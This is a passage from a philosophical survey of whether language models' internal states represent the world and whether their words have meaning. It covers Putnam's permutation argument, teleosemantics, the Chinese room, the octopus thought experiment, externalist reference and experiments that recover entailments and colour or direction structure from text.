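| "is in Italy" | Rome | Oslo |
| "is north of" | Oslo–Rome, Oslo–Cairo, Rome–Cairo | Rome–Oslo, Rome–Cairo, Oslo–Cairo |

With the swapped references, "Rome is in Italy" is about Oslo, and it is true because "is in Italy" now applies to Oslo. "Oslo is north of Rome" is still true because it is about Rome and Oslo, in that order, and this pair is on the new list. "Cairo is north of Oslo" is still false because it is about Cairo and Rome, which is not on the list. No sentence in the language changes its truth value, because the same swap was applied to the names and the predicates. This works for any number of objects and any way of shuffling them. Every true sentence of English would stay true if "Rome" referred to a teapot, as long as we adjusted the other words to match.

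Putnam argued that we cannot fix what "Rome" refers to by saying that Rome, and not Oslo, caused people to use the word. In his view, this only adds another sentence to the theory. We can reinterpret "causes" along with the other words, so that "Rome causes people to say 'Rome'" stays true even though "Rome" refers to Oslo.

David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that Putnam had confused a constraint on reference with a sentence that describes the constraint. If words refer along causal links, they refer along the actual links, whatever the word "causes" may mean. Lewis's own constraint was that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural properties, those shared by things that really are alike. In a world with all its cities, the swapped "is north of" would mean something like "is north of, with Oslo and Rome trading places", which is less natural than the ordinary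 relation. The same principle favours "green" over "grue".

Putnam thought Lewis's appeal to natural properties left reference a mystery, since Lewis had not explained how a property's naturalness could attach a word to it. Other philosophers have used naturalness to answer Newman's objection, by counting only natural relations as structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos replied that a theory can make significant claims about unnatural relations too.

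Lewis seems to be right that a constraint can hold without anyone describing it, just as objects fell before anyone had a word for gravity. But naturalness does not settle whether a language model represents the positions of cities or the patterns in how people write about them, because neither is an artificial construction like the swapped "is north of".

### A match that the system uses

Most philosophers who think that structure matters to representation add that the system must use the match between its internal structure and the world. Williams draws on Nicholas Shea's version of this requirement, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For Shea, a system exploits the correspondence only if later processing responds to the relations among the internal states and the system's success at its task depends on how well those relations match the domain.

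Shea's example shows why the first condition is necessary. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match some relation among nearby objects. The colours don't represent those objects, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Williams illustrates the second condition with a frog. The distances between patterns of activity in its brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to these patterns, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog gets fed.

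The map in a rat's hippocampus is a standard example that meets both conditions. The hippocampus contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so the connections between cells match the layout of the places. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running through this network without the rat moving. If the connections matched the layout badly, the rat would take bad routes.

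These conditions also answer Newman's objection. The internal relation must affect processing and the external relation must affect success, so an arbitrary list of pairs does not qualify as either.

To show that a language model meets the first condition, researchers have to find relations between its internal states that affect what it does. Williams's best example is a 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When asked for Poland's capital, a model produced the answer "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activity. The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other prompts. The model now tended to say "Beijing" instead of "China", and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia". The edit had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. In the others, the step from country to capital seems to be a relation between vectors that the model uses.

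The second condition is harder to test because the relations between countries and capitals resemble the relations between their names in text. Since people often write "Warsaw" near "Poland", the model may be exploiting a match with word statistics, and its match with political geography would then be a side effect. Williams proposes separating the two with cases in which they differ. "Sydney" probably appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, and "Lagos" probably appears near "Nigeria" more often than "Abuja" does. Researchers could edit the model's states to match either the capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which edit improves performance more.

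Chen and colleagues came close to this when they moved the represented positions of cities. Williams points out that they did not compare their edits with edits towards word statistics. He also questions their measure of success, which was the number of correct answers. Their two models had learned only to predict text, so he thinks the right measure was how probable an answer is in human writing. His example of Poland moving its capital shows that the two measures can give different results.

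Williams argues that a system trained only to predict text could exploit matches between its internal structure and the world, not just matches with text. Suppose a prompt asks for a continuation in the style of someone who is bad at geography. A model might predict the mistakes by starting from the true capitals and altering them. Its task would be to produce probable text, but its success would depend on its internal structure matching the world. Experiments are needed to determine whether any model works this way.

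### The frog and the bee

A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner explain the difficulty with a frog whose neural state is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. No state could ever be wrong on this theory, because anything that triggered it would become part of what it represents. Adding that the frog uses the state to guide its tongue doesn't solve the problem, because the frog uses it the same way in both cases.

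The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. Frogs snap in response to the state because doing so often fed their ancestors flies, and frogs that ate more left more offspring. Bees play no part in this explanation, so a frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented the bee. Theories of this type, called teleosemantics, judge whether a state is correct or incorrect by its selection history, the past process that explains why the state is there. Natural selection is one such process. Shea also includes learning from feedback and whatever helps an individual organism to survive.

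Evolutionary history does not fully determine what a frog's internal state represents. The things that fed the frog's ancestors were small, dark and moving, and they were both flies and food. Their appearance did not nourish the frogs, so we can rule it out as what the state represents. It is less clear whether the state represents flies or food, and so whether a frog that catches a nutritious beetle has made a mistake. The theory also implies, awkwardly, that an exact duplicate of a frog, formed by chance, would represent nothing because it has no evolutionary history.

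For neural networks, Millière and Buckner turn these ideas into two testable conditions. The *information condition* requires that the internal state reliably carry information about some feature, and researchers test for this with a probe. The *use condition* requires that this information guide later processing, and researchers test for this by editing the state.

If a theory supplies a standard of correctness, a third test can check whether the state can be wrong, which passing the first two does not show. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" instead of "is". Researchers can check whether the probe reads the subject as plural. If it does, they can change only the state, from plural to singular. If the model then writes "is", the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the mistake would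 have come from somewhere else. Davis's test with the misplaced cities relies on the same idea.

### What training selects for

Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps whatever internal states help reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that training is a selection process and argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. The disagreement is mostly about what training selects these states to do.

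*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023; final version 2026) makes the most developed case that states in a language model can be about the world. It requires a causal link through which the state carries information about the world, and a history that gave the state the function of carrying it. Text provides the link, because people write about things they have seen and done. This link is indirect, as is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities, which they know only from books and pictures. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the same point about indirect links, but finds the functional requirement more difficult.

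Coelho Mollo and Millière think that fine-tuning can meet this requirement because it rewards accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. If a state survives this training because the information it carries helped produce true answers, then carrying that information is its function. A model that sometimes invents facts can still have states about the world, just as a frog's internal state can be about flies even though it sometimes responds to a bee.

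*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects this conclusion while using the same theory of representation. It argues that before fine-tuning, a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of the model's answers.

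The raters' beliefs might be the better candidate. Suppose most of the people rating answers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will mark "Canberra" as wrong, and training will strengthen the states that lead to "Sydney". Nothing in the model's training penalises an error that its raters share, whereas a frog that swallows a pebble gets no food, whatever the pebble looked like. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to feed and flee, and that a language model gets its connection to the world only from its human raters.

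The objection is strong, but it may also rule out cases we would accept. A pupil who learns astronomy entirely from a teacher's marks will also pick up the teacher's mistakes, yet we would still say that her beliefs are about Saturn and not about her teacher's opinions. A defender of the objection could reply that the pupil can see things for herself, and that much of what she thinks has a history independent of the teacher's marks. But raters often believe an answer because it is true, perhaps after looking it up, so both the fact and their belief help to explain the reward. The frog's history did not settle whether its state was about flies or food, and a chatbot's history may likewise not settle whether its states are about facts or well-founded beliefs.

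Other kinds of training avoid the problem because the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, developers can reward a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on the Brains Blog, also discuss robots trained on images, language and records of movement. Training preserves some of such a system's internal states because they help it choose actions that have the right effect on its surroundings, which is much closer to the frog's situation. They stress that a camera or a body is not enough. If someone attaches a language model to a robot only to translate commands, the model's states have the same history as before and represent nothing new.

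### Can predicting text be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining should favour states that track what the text is about, at least in some domains. They rely on the argument from compression, and add that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Their best case is Othello-GPT, in which states that match the board survived because they helped to predict moves.

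A part can have a function that the whole lacks. For example, a calculator's function is to give answers, but it contains a memory whose function is to store a number. Similarly, a network whose function is to predict text could contain a part whose function is to track the board. Williams's description of pretraining seems to count against this, since training rewards a falsehood if most people write it, but that description concerns the function of the network as a whole.

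Othello is less helpful here than it looks, because the list of moves completely determines the board. The board cannot change independently of the moves, whereas Poland could move its capital without changing any existing text. Suppose someone writes down C4 when the player actually chose C5. The network's internal board will then match the written record rather than the actual board. The network could be described as mistaken about the game, or as right about the game that the record describes. Its training gives no reason to prefer the first description, since it was trained only to predict records. Othello-GPT therefore shows that text prediction can produce a state that tracks something more abstract than neighbouring words, but not that the state is about anything outside the record.

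Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a pretrained model could acquire a function while it processes a prompt. If the prompt contains several examples of a task about the world, the model may infer the goal and favour internal states that serve it. This stretches the theory a long way, because a pattern that appears during one prompt lacks the history of past success that explains why the frog's state exists.

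The states of a language model may also represent something that doesn't fit human concepts. A model may track features that are useful for prediction or reward but that we have no word for. Probes would miss these features because they find only what researchers look for.

### A class of appropriate texts

Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole represents, starting from how scientists and map readers use models. He considers three accounts of what makes something a model of one thing rather than another, and prefers the account on which norms about the proper use of a model determine what it represents. Another account is that a model represents its target by resembling it, but then a map that gets a city badly wrong would not be a map of that city. The remaining account is that the user decides, but then misuse would be impossible, and someone who tries to find their way round Brussels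 with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map.

A language model's developers set many of these norms. They remove duplicate passages and texts containing blacklisted words, and use software to filter out writing too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Then they fine-tune the model towards the kind of answer they want. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate texts, and that its answers are mostly fictitious members of this class. Talking to a chatbot is therefore a kind of fiction in which the user's imagination plays a central role.

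This is compatible with the view that some states inside the model are about the world. A printed map represents Lisbon because of how people use maps, and we can explain this without asking what the ink represents for the paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the parts of a system that guides its own behaviour, and those parts could have their own functions whatever users take the whole system to be. The standard of appropriateness may also depend on the world. If developers count a false answer to a factual question as inappropriate, the facts partly determine which texts count as appropriate.

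*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. This is plausible for many subjects. A system that works out what well-informed chemists believe about a reaction needs to keep track of much the same substances and quantities as one that works out what happens in the flask, and their answers differ only where the chemists are wrong.

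## Meaning learned from text alone

Philosophers try to find out what a network's internal states represent by asking how the network uses them and what training selected them for. An older argument holds that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what words mean, whatever goes on inside it. If that is right, examining the internal states is unnecessary. The argument's defenders usually present it through one of three thought experiments.

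### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and the rulebook tells him which characters to send back based only on the shapes of those he receives. His replies read like a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word of it. A computer also handles symbols by their shape, so in his view running a program is never enough for understanding. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes his conclusion that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality", where "intentionality" means being about something.

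Many critics replied that Searle is only part of the system and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Neither argument would persuade the other side. Searle also meant his conclusion to apply to any rulebook, whether it lists replies, like the tape in Block's machine, or gives a method for building a model of each story and drawing conclusions from it. We therefore cannot use the thought experiment to determine which kind of rulebook a language model resembles.

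In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters that the learner does not understand. In Harnad's answer, some words are linked directly to the world, and others can be learned from descriptions that use those words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

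*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the argument to language models. Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen life on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

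*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that Bender and Koller make two claims: that the octopus does not know what the words stand for, and that it could not even keep passing for someone who does. The first claim does not depend on how well the octopus replies, so the bear example supports only the second, and only weakly. The octopus had read only the messages of two people who had presumably never discussed bears, whereas language models have read countless accounts of animal attacks and have no trouble with such a question today.

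### The argument in premises

The three stories share an argument:

1. Training on text supplies only form, meaning the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form does not determine that relation.

A system that learns only from text therefore cannot learn meaning.

For Harnad, the "something outside language" in the second premise is the things that words stand for, while for Bender and Koller it is communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across. Millière and Buckner relate this to a distinction between the standing meaning of an expression and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. "It's cold in here" has a standing meaning about temperature, but the speaker may be asking someone to close a window. A system with no intentions of its own might still learn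 standing meaning from text, so an argument about intent does not automatically apply to standing meaning.

Søgaard adds that Searle's version needs the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and that this premise is empirical and could be false. Syntax here means the patterns in which words follow one another. If those patterns carry traces of what the words mean, a good enough learner might recover some of that meaning.

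### Borrowed names

The argument also assumes that a system's words mean something only if the system itself has learned how they relate to the world. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that this is false of people. According to Kripke, somebody gives a person a name, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Later speakers refer to that person because of this chain, even if they know almost nothing about him. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. On this view, called externalism, reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

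Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply to language models the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history of use. In one version of their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved it. Her word must therefore refer to Peano, although she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. A language model also gets "Peano" from people who used it to refer to Peano, so its inputs are "strings of text with natural histories".

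This reply does not dispute the three premises, since form does not have to determine reference if history does. But a speaker can refer to something without knowing anything true about it, as Lucy does with Peano. A language model could likewise refer to Peano, Paris and protons and still be wrong about all of them. Whether it refers in this sense is therefore not evidence for or against its having a semantic model.

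In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) describe the same facts less favourably. They argue that language models get round Harnad's problem, rather than solving it, by "exploiting pre-grounded human content". Their diagram of how people and language models arrive at statements about the world gives people an extra arrow for experience. Someone who is unsure what colour snow is can read about it or go and look, but a language model can only read about it. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept all of this, since they think Lucy borrows a reference that others have fixed.

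### Does borrowing take an intention?

Kripke held that a speaker who learns a name borrows its reference only if she intends to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models cannot meet this condition and that their output therefore means nothing.

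Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a speaker says depends on what she intends. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but she mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, even though it is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. They extend the point to pronouns, to words such as "tall" and finally to all language, because a speaker must also intend to follow one set of conventions and not another. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada. In their view, if a chatbot has no intentions, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means, even when it writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an "ersatz" meaning, as they would if an ant happened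 to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence.

The intentions they require are modest. Sita does not have to think about her words or be able to describe what she is doing. She has two concepts for the word "bat", one of the animal and one of the sports equipment, and her intention is simply that one of them, and not the other, led her to speak. If she named an aardvark Peano, she would acquire a second concept that explained her uses of the pet's name.

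This standard makes the question empirical, and here Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is weak. Their claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about is true only of the vector at the network's input. Millière and Buckner explain that each token starts with a generic vector, which the network then refines from layer to layer according to the context. They also cite an experiment by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models mark an entity and its attributes in a prompt with a shared vector that keeps them apart from other entities. If one internal state leads a model to write about the animal and a different one leads it to write about the cricket bat, the model has something very like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that either state is about bats, but their argument would then rest on that denial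 rather than on the ambiguity of the word.

Other philosophers think that borrowing a reference does not require an intention, and Millière and Buckner report two versions of this view. Steffen Koch argues that the intention in Kripke's account keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that a language model's design does the same because engineers build it to reproduce the patterns in its training text. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough, since people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and children use names competently at an early age.

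Koch's proposal also has to account for names that users introduce. If a user writes that she has an aardvark called Napoleon, a good chatbot will use the name for the aardvark for the rest of the conversation, so its design does not simply preserve the reference that was most common in training. But the chatbot still continues an earlier use of the name. It follows the user, who introduced the name with ordinary intentions, instead of the history books.

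The same answer deals with one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections to another externalist view, which holds that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system has stored under it. A model may have been trained on text about thousands of people called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source, they say, the name will refer to the boxer even when the model is giving a customer called Muhammad his credit score. The name refers to the customer if the chain of use can run through the conversation.

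### Names that a model invents

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers and other technologies for passing on what people have written. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the machine has no intentions. Language models produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think these sentences can inherit meaning from the words in the training text because the models combine those words in ways people can understand.

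Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has meaning only because the machine leaves the text unchanged. A handwritten copy so careless that Carson's sentences disappeared would no longer have her meaning. Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own view. A language model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and make up a name for one part of it. Nobody has used the name that way before, so the model has no earlier meaning to pass on.

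Lederman and Mahowald's solution is that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most practical way to explain its behaviour. On this view, a model that names part of its drawing may have the intention that a new name requires. Pepp suggests instead that it may have a simpler ability to have a particular object in mind. An advantage of Lederman and Mahowald's solution is that one can test it. Suppose a model draws a robot and calls its left antenna "the zib". A user asks it to make the zib longer, then to draw the robot from behind, then to say which side the zib is on now. If the model gets all of this right, it would be hard to explain its behaviour without saying that it kept track of what it had named. But inventing names then requires much more of a system than borrowing them, and a model that merely passed on its training text would fail.

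### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Other defenders of language models reject the second premise. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes mostly from how concepts relate to one another. "Justice" has no obvious object to point to, and no perpetual motion machine exists, but both terms are meaningful. On this view, known as conceptual role semantics, understanding "perpetual motion machine" largely consists of knowing what follows if something is one, such as that it would never need fuel. Text contains plenty of evidence about such connections.

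The view works best for logical words. To understand "and" is to be ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false", without meaning anything by it. They argue that "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins express something that can be true or false, and that a model's sentences do not. This objection relies on their earlier argument about intentions, so anyone who rejected that argument can reject this one. But they are right that a pattern of inferences, like any other structure, can fit more than one subject.

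Holism is an older difficulty. If the meaning of "whale" depends on all the inferences people make with it, then someone who learns that whales are mammals has changed what she means by "whale", and presumably by "mammal" and "sea". No two people would mean the same thing, and every adjustment of a network's weights during training would alter every meaning in it. The usual solution is to require only that two people's concepts have similar roles, but this leaves open how similar the roles must be.

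Another objection, which Millière and Buckner consider the most serious, is that a model that predicts text learns which words tend to occur together, and this is different from learning what follows from what. "Fish" often comes with "chips", but one cannot infer chips from fish. Unlike an inference, a correlation also can't be right or wrong, only strong or weak. Ned Block, one of the founders of this theory of meaning, also required conceptual roles to connect what a creature perceives with what it does, and a text model has neither perception nor action in the ordinary sense. Søgaard thinks it would be odd to deny that language models have learned inferential relations, given how well they do on tests of synonyms, categories and what follows from what. A sceptic can reply that good results on such tests do not show how a model got them. Whether text contains the information about inferences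 at all is a separate question, and it has a mathematical answer.

### What speakers do not bother to say

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. People rarely state the obvious, so hardly anyone writes "I have two cats. I have a cat." In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this tendency into a method for discovering entailments from the statistics of text.

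They begin with simple speakers who pick sentences at random from all those they believe to be true. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and the language has only three sentences: "He has none", "He has at least one" and "He has at least two". Each speaker knows how many cats John has and says two sentences. A third of the speakers know that he has two, and they say each of the four possible pairs a quarter of the time. Nobody else can truthfully say "at least two", so "at least two" followed by "at least one" makes up 1/12 of all texts, the same as "at least two" said twice. The shares differ when "at least one" comes first. "At least one" followed by "at least two" makes up only 1/12 of all texts, but "at least one" said twice makes up 5/12, because speakers who know of only one cat have nothing else to say.

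Merrill and colleagues proved that this holds in general. With such speakers, *x* entails *y* if and only if the text *xy* is exactly as probable as *xx*. A perfect predictor has learned these probabilities, so one can determine every entailment from its predictions without knowing what any sentence is about.

Real people try to be informative and brief. For speakers who balance the two, the test becomes

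*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The right-hand side compares saying *y* a second time with stopping. Since the repetition tells the listener nothing new, this ratio depends only on how much effort *y* takes to say. If *y* is just as unattractive after *x* as it is after itself, it adds nothing to *x*, and so *x* entails it.

These theorems count against the third premise, because they show that form can determine at least one relation that most linguists regard as part of meaning. But they assume a perfect predictor. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by simply counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the number OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test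 uses the probability that someone says the same thing twice. This happens so rarely that getting its probability wrong barely affects the model's overall predictive accuracy. In 2022, Merrill and colleagues doubted that the method would work on the language models of the time.

### The test works backwards

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the score on language models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished entailed from other sentences well above chance, and it generally did better with models that were better at predicting text. In one model whose training they could follow step by step, results on three of the collections improved sharply at about the same time, after roughly a billion tokens.

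According to the theory, people avoid saying what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be unusually improbable. In the models, however, they were unusually probable. The predicted pattern held only for a few constructions, mainly those with "and" and "or" and those with numbers.

To find out why, the researchers looked for sentences that followed from the five before them. These made up 0.24 per cent of the sentences they checked in Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in about 20,000. The theory had left out that people repeat themselves for good reasons, for example when they explain something.

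The result supports both sides. The models' predictions depend on what sentences mean, as the optimists had expected. But the researchers could tell whether a higher or lower score indicated entailment only because they had sentence pairs labeled by people who already understood English. The octopus has no such labels. To recover entailments from the messages, it would also have to work out why the islanders sometimes repeat themselves. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen had proved that an ideal predictor contains all entailments as long as every difference in meaning changes the probability of some text, but their proof gives no procedure for extracting them.

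Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But the statistics would usually differ. If "at least two" and "at least one" swapped meanings, truthful speakers would use them in different situations and combine them differently. The statistics would stay the same only if the new meanings preserved all the relations among sentences, as they did when Putnam swapped what names and predicates refer to.

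### A number that no test can settle

The 2021 paper by Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues contains the best-known negative result. It grew out of another of Bender and Koller's examples, in which a system has to learn what programs do by reading their code, without seeing them run. One reply was that programmers write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that *x* equals 3 just after a line that sets *x* to 3. These tests usually pass, so the text contains clues about what the code does.

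Merrill and colleagues gave the learner unlimited clues of this kind. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the result is always correct. If each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value as a given expression. It uses that string's place in the order as a stand-in for the expression's meaning, so two expressions get the same stand-in exactly when they have the same value.

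The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. For example, each language in a family of programming languages could have its own secret number *M*, which may be infinite. A short program checks whether some number *n* is less than *M*. If *M* is infinite, the answer is always "true". A learner that has tried values of *n* up to a million and always got "true" cannot rule out that *M* is a million and one. However many questions it asks, some finite *M* would have produced the same answers, so it can never be sure that the program is equivalent to "true".

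In natural languages, an expression's contribution to a sentence's meaning can also depend on context. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves that natural languages violate the condition that guarantees success. For example, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same person, but Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does.

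The theorem is correct, but it does little to support the sceptic's case, because no learner could determine the secret number from finite evidence, whether or not that evidence is text. Someone who could run the program all day would face the same problem after a million trials. The proof also requires that the learner never make a mistake, even for enormous numbers. If *n* cannot exceed a million, the learner can find out everything it needs with about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

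### Colours and compass points

Entailments do not determine what words refer to, because Putnam's swap of Oslo and Rome would not change any of them. A system could therefore learn all the entailments in English from text without learning which city is which. Colours and directions are good cases for testing how much such a system would still be missing, because people know them through their senses and researchers can measure how they relate to one another.

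In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether words for similar colours have similar vectors in language models trained on text. They used 18 colour words and 330 coloured chips, and placed the chips in a space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The best agreement between the two measures of similarity was a Kendall's tau of 0.33, which means they agreed on which of two pairs of colours was more alike about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. The vectors therefore loosely reflected how colours look to people.

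Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect such knowledge to something outside ordinary text. They made small grids of typed characters in which the position of one special character showed a direction, such as "left" or "north-east". GPT-3 saw about 20 examples with the correct word and then had to name the direction in new grids. According to a summary by AI-SCHOLAR, its first answer was right about 45 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the eight compass directions would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Smaller models almost completely failed.

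The researchers compared GPT-3's results on different versions of this world. In one version, they rotated everything, so that "north" might point right and "east" down. The directions kept the same relations to one another, and GPT-3 did about as well as before. In another, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed those relations, and GPT-3 did worse. A model that had only memorised that north is at the top of a map would have done badly in both. GPT-3 could also name some directions that had not appeared in the examples, as one would expect if it already represented how the directions were arranged and needed the examples only to determine the rotation. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that it did well on a similar test with colours, where the examples paired colour words with the numbers that computers use to display those colours.

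These results make the size of the gap clearer. The relations among eight compass directions stay the same under eight rotations, or 16 transformations if mirror images are included. Someone who knew only those relations would have to choose among 16 ways of matching the directions to the world. That choice takes four bits of information, which two well-chosen examples would supply. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text may teach a model enough structure for it to learn the connection to the world from very little data. Harnad's zebra example works similarly, with a few words tied to experience and the rest defined by description.

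Most of our concepts form a far less regular pattern than a compass. If a pattern has no symmetries, one can in principle match it to another without any examples. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries this way by lining up the word vectors of two languages without using any known translations. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Jiaang Li, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Anders Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A linear map could take word vectors to the vectors for the corresponding pictures with some precision.

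Søgaard takes such results to show that language models have at least "weak" referential semantics, by which he means a relation between words and some representation of the world. A sceptic will answer that matching one set of vectors to another connects neither set to the world itself. Harnad had made a similar point about people who decipher lost languages, who succeed because they already speak a language and know the world it describes. The objection is fair against the claim that a text-trained model refers to red things. But the matches do show that someone with the vectors for "red" and "orange" is missing much less than the reader of the Chinese dictionary seemed to be.

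### Adding pictures, video and action

Many models now learn from images, video or the movements of robots as well as from text. The first premise is false of these models, but whether to give up the conclusion too depends on one's reasons for accepting that conclusion.

Harnad thinks a camera is the right kind of addition because it could supply the basic connections from which descriptions build up the rest. But when critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, Searle replied that the camera's signals could reach him in the room as more Chinese characters, which he still wouldn't understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly argue that a transformer receives only numbers, whatever the data, so it cannot determine whether they encode language, amino acids or "the brain activity of a fish".

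This argument would also show that people's brain states are not about what they see. Cells in the visual cortex receive only electrical signals from other cells, and nothing in those signals shows that they came from an eye. If people's brain states are about what they see, it must be because of how the brain is connected to its surroundings, and the same could be true of a machine with a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a camera is neither enough nor necessary for a machine's states to be about the world.

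If meaning is communicative intent, as Bender and Koller hold, adding pictures to the training text would do little to help a model learn it. A million photographs of bears do not show what someone wants when she writes that a bear is chasing her. Conversation would help more, because a listener who misunderstands what a speaker wants soon finds out.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the physicist Joo Yull Rhee argues that the debate relies on too simple a picture of reference, as a hook that joins one word to one thing. We cannot see such hooks in other people, so we judge whether someone is talking about Paris by whether she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and stick to the subject. Rhee calls this combination of abilities, memories and associations a referential profile. People's profiles include what they have seen and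 felt. A language model's profile is second-hand, and he thinks it may support a derivative kind of reference without any understanding. If he is right, giving a model pictures would fill in part of a profile it already has, and we should not expect a sharp line between models that refer and models that do not.

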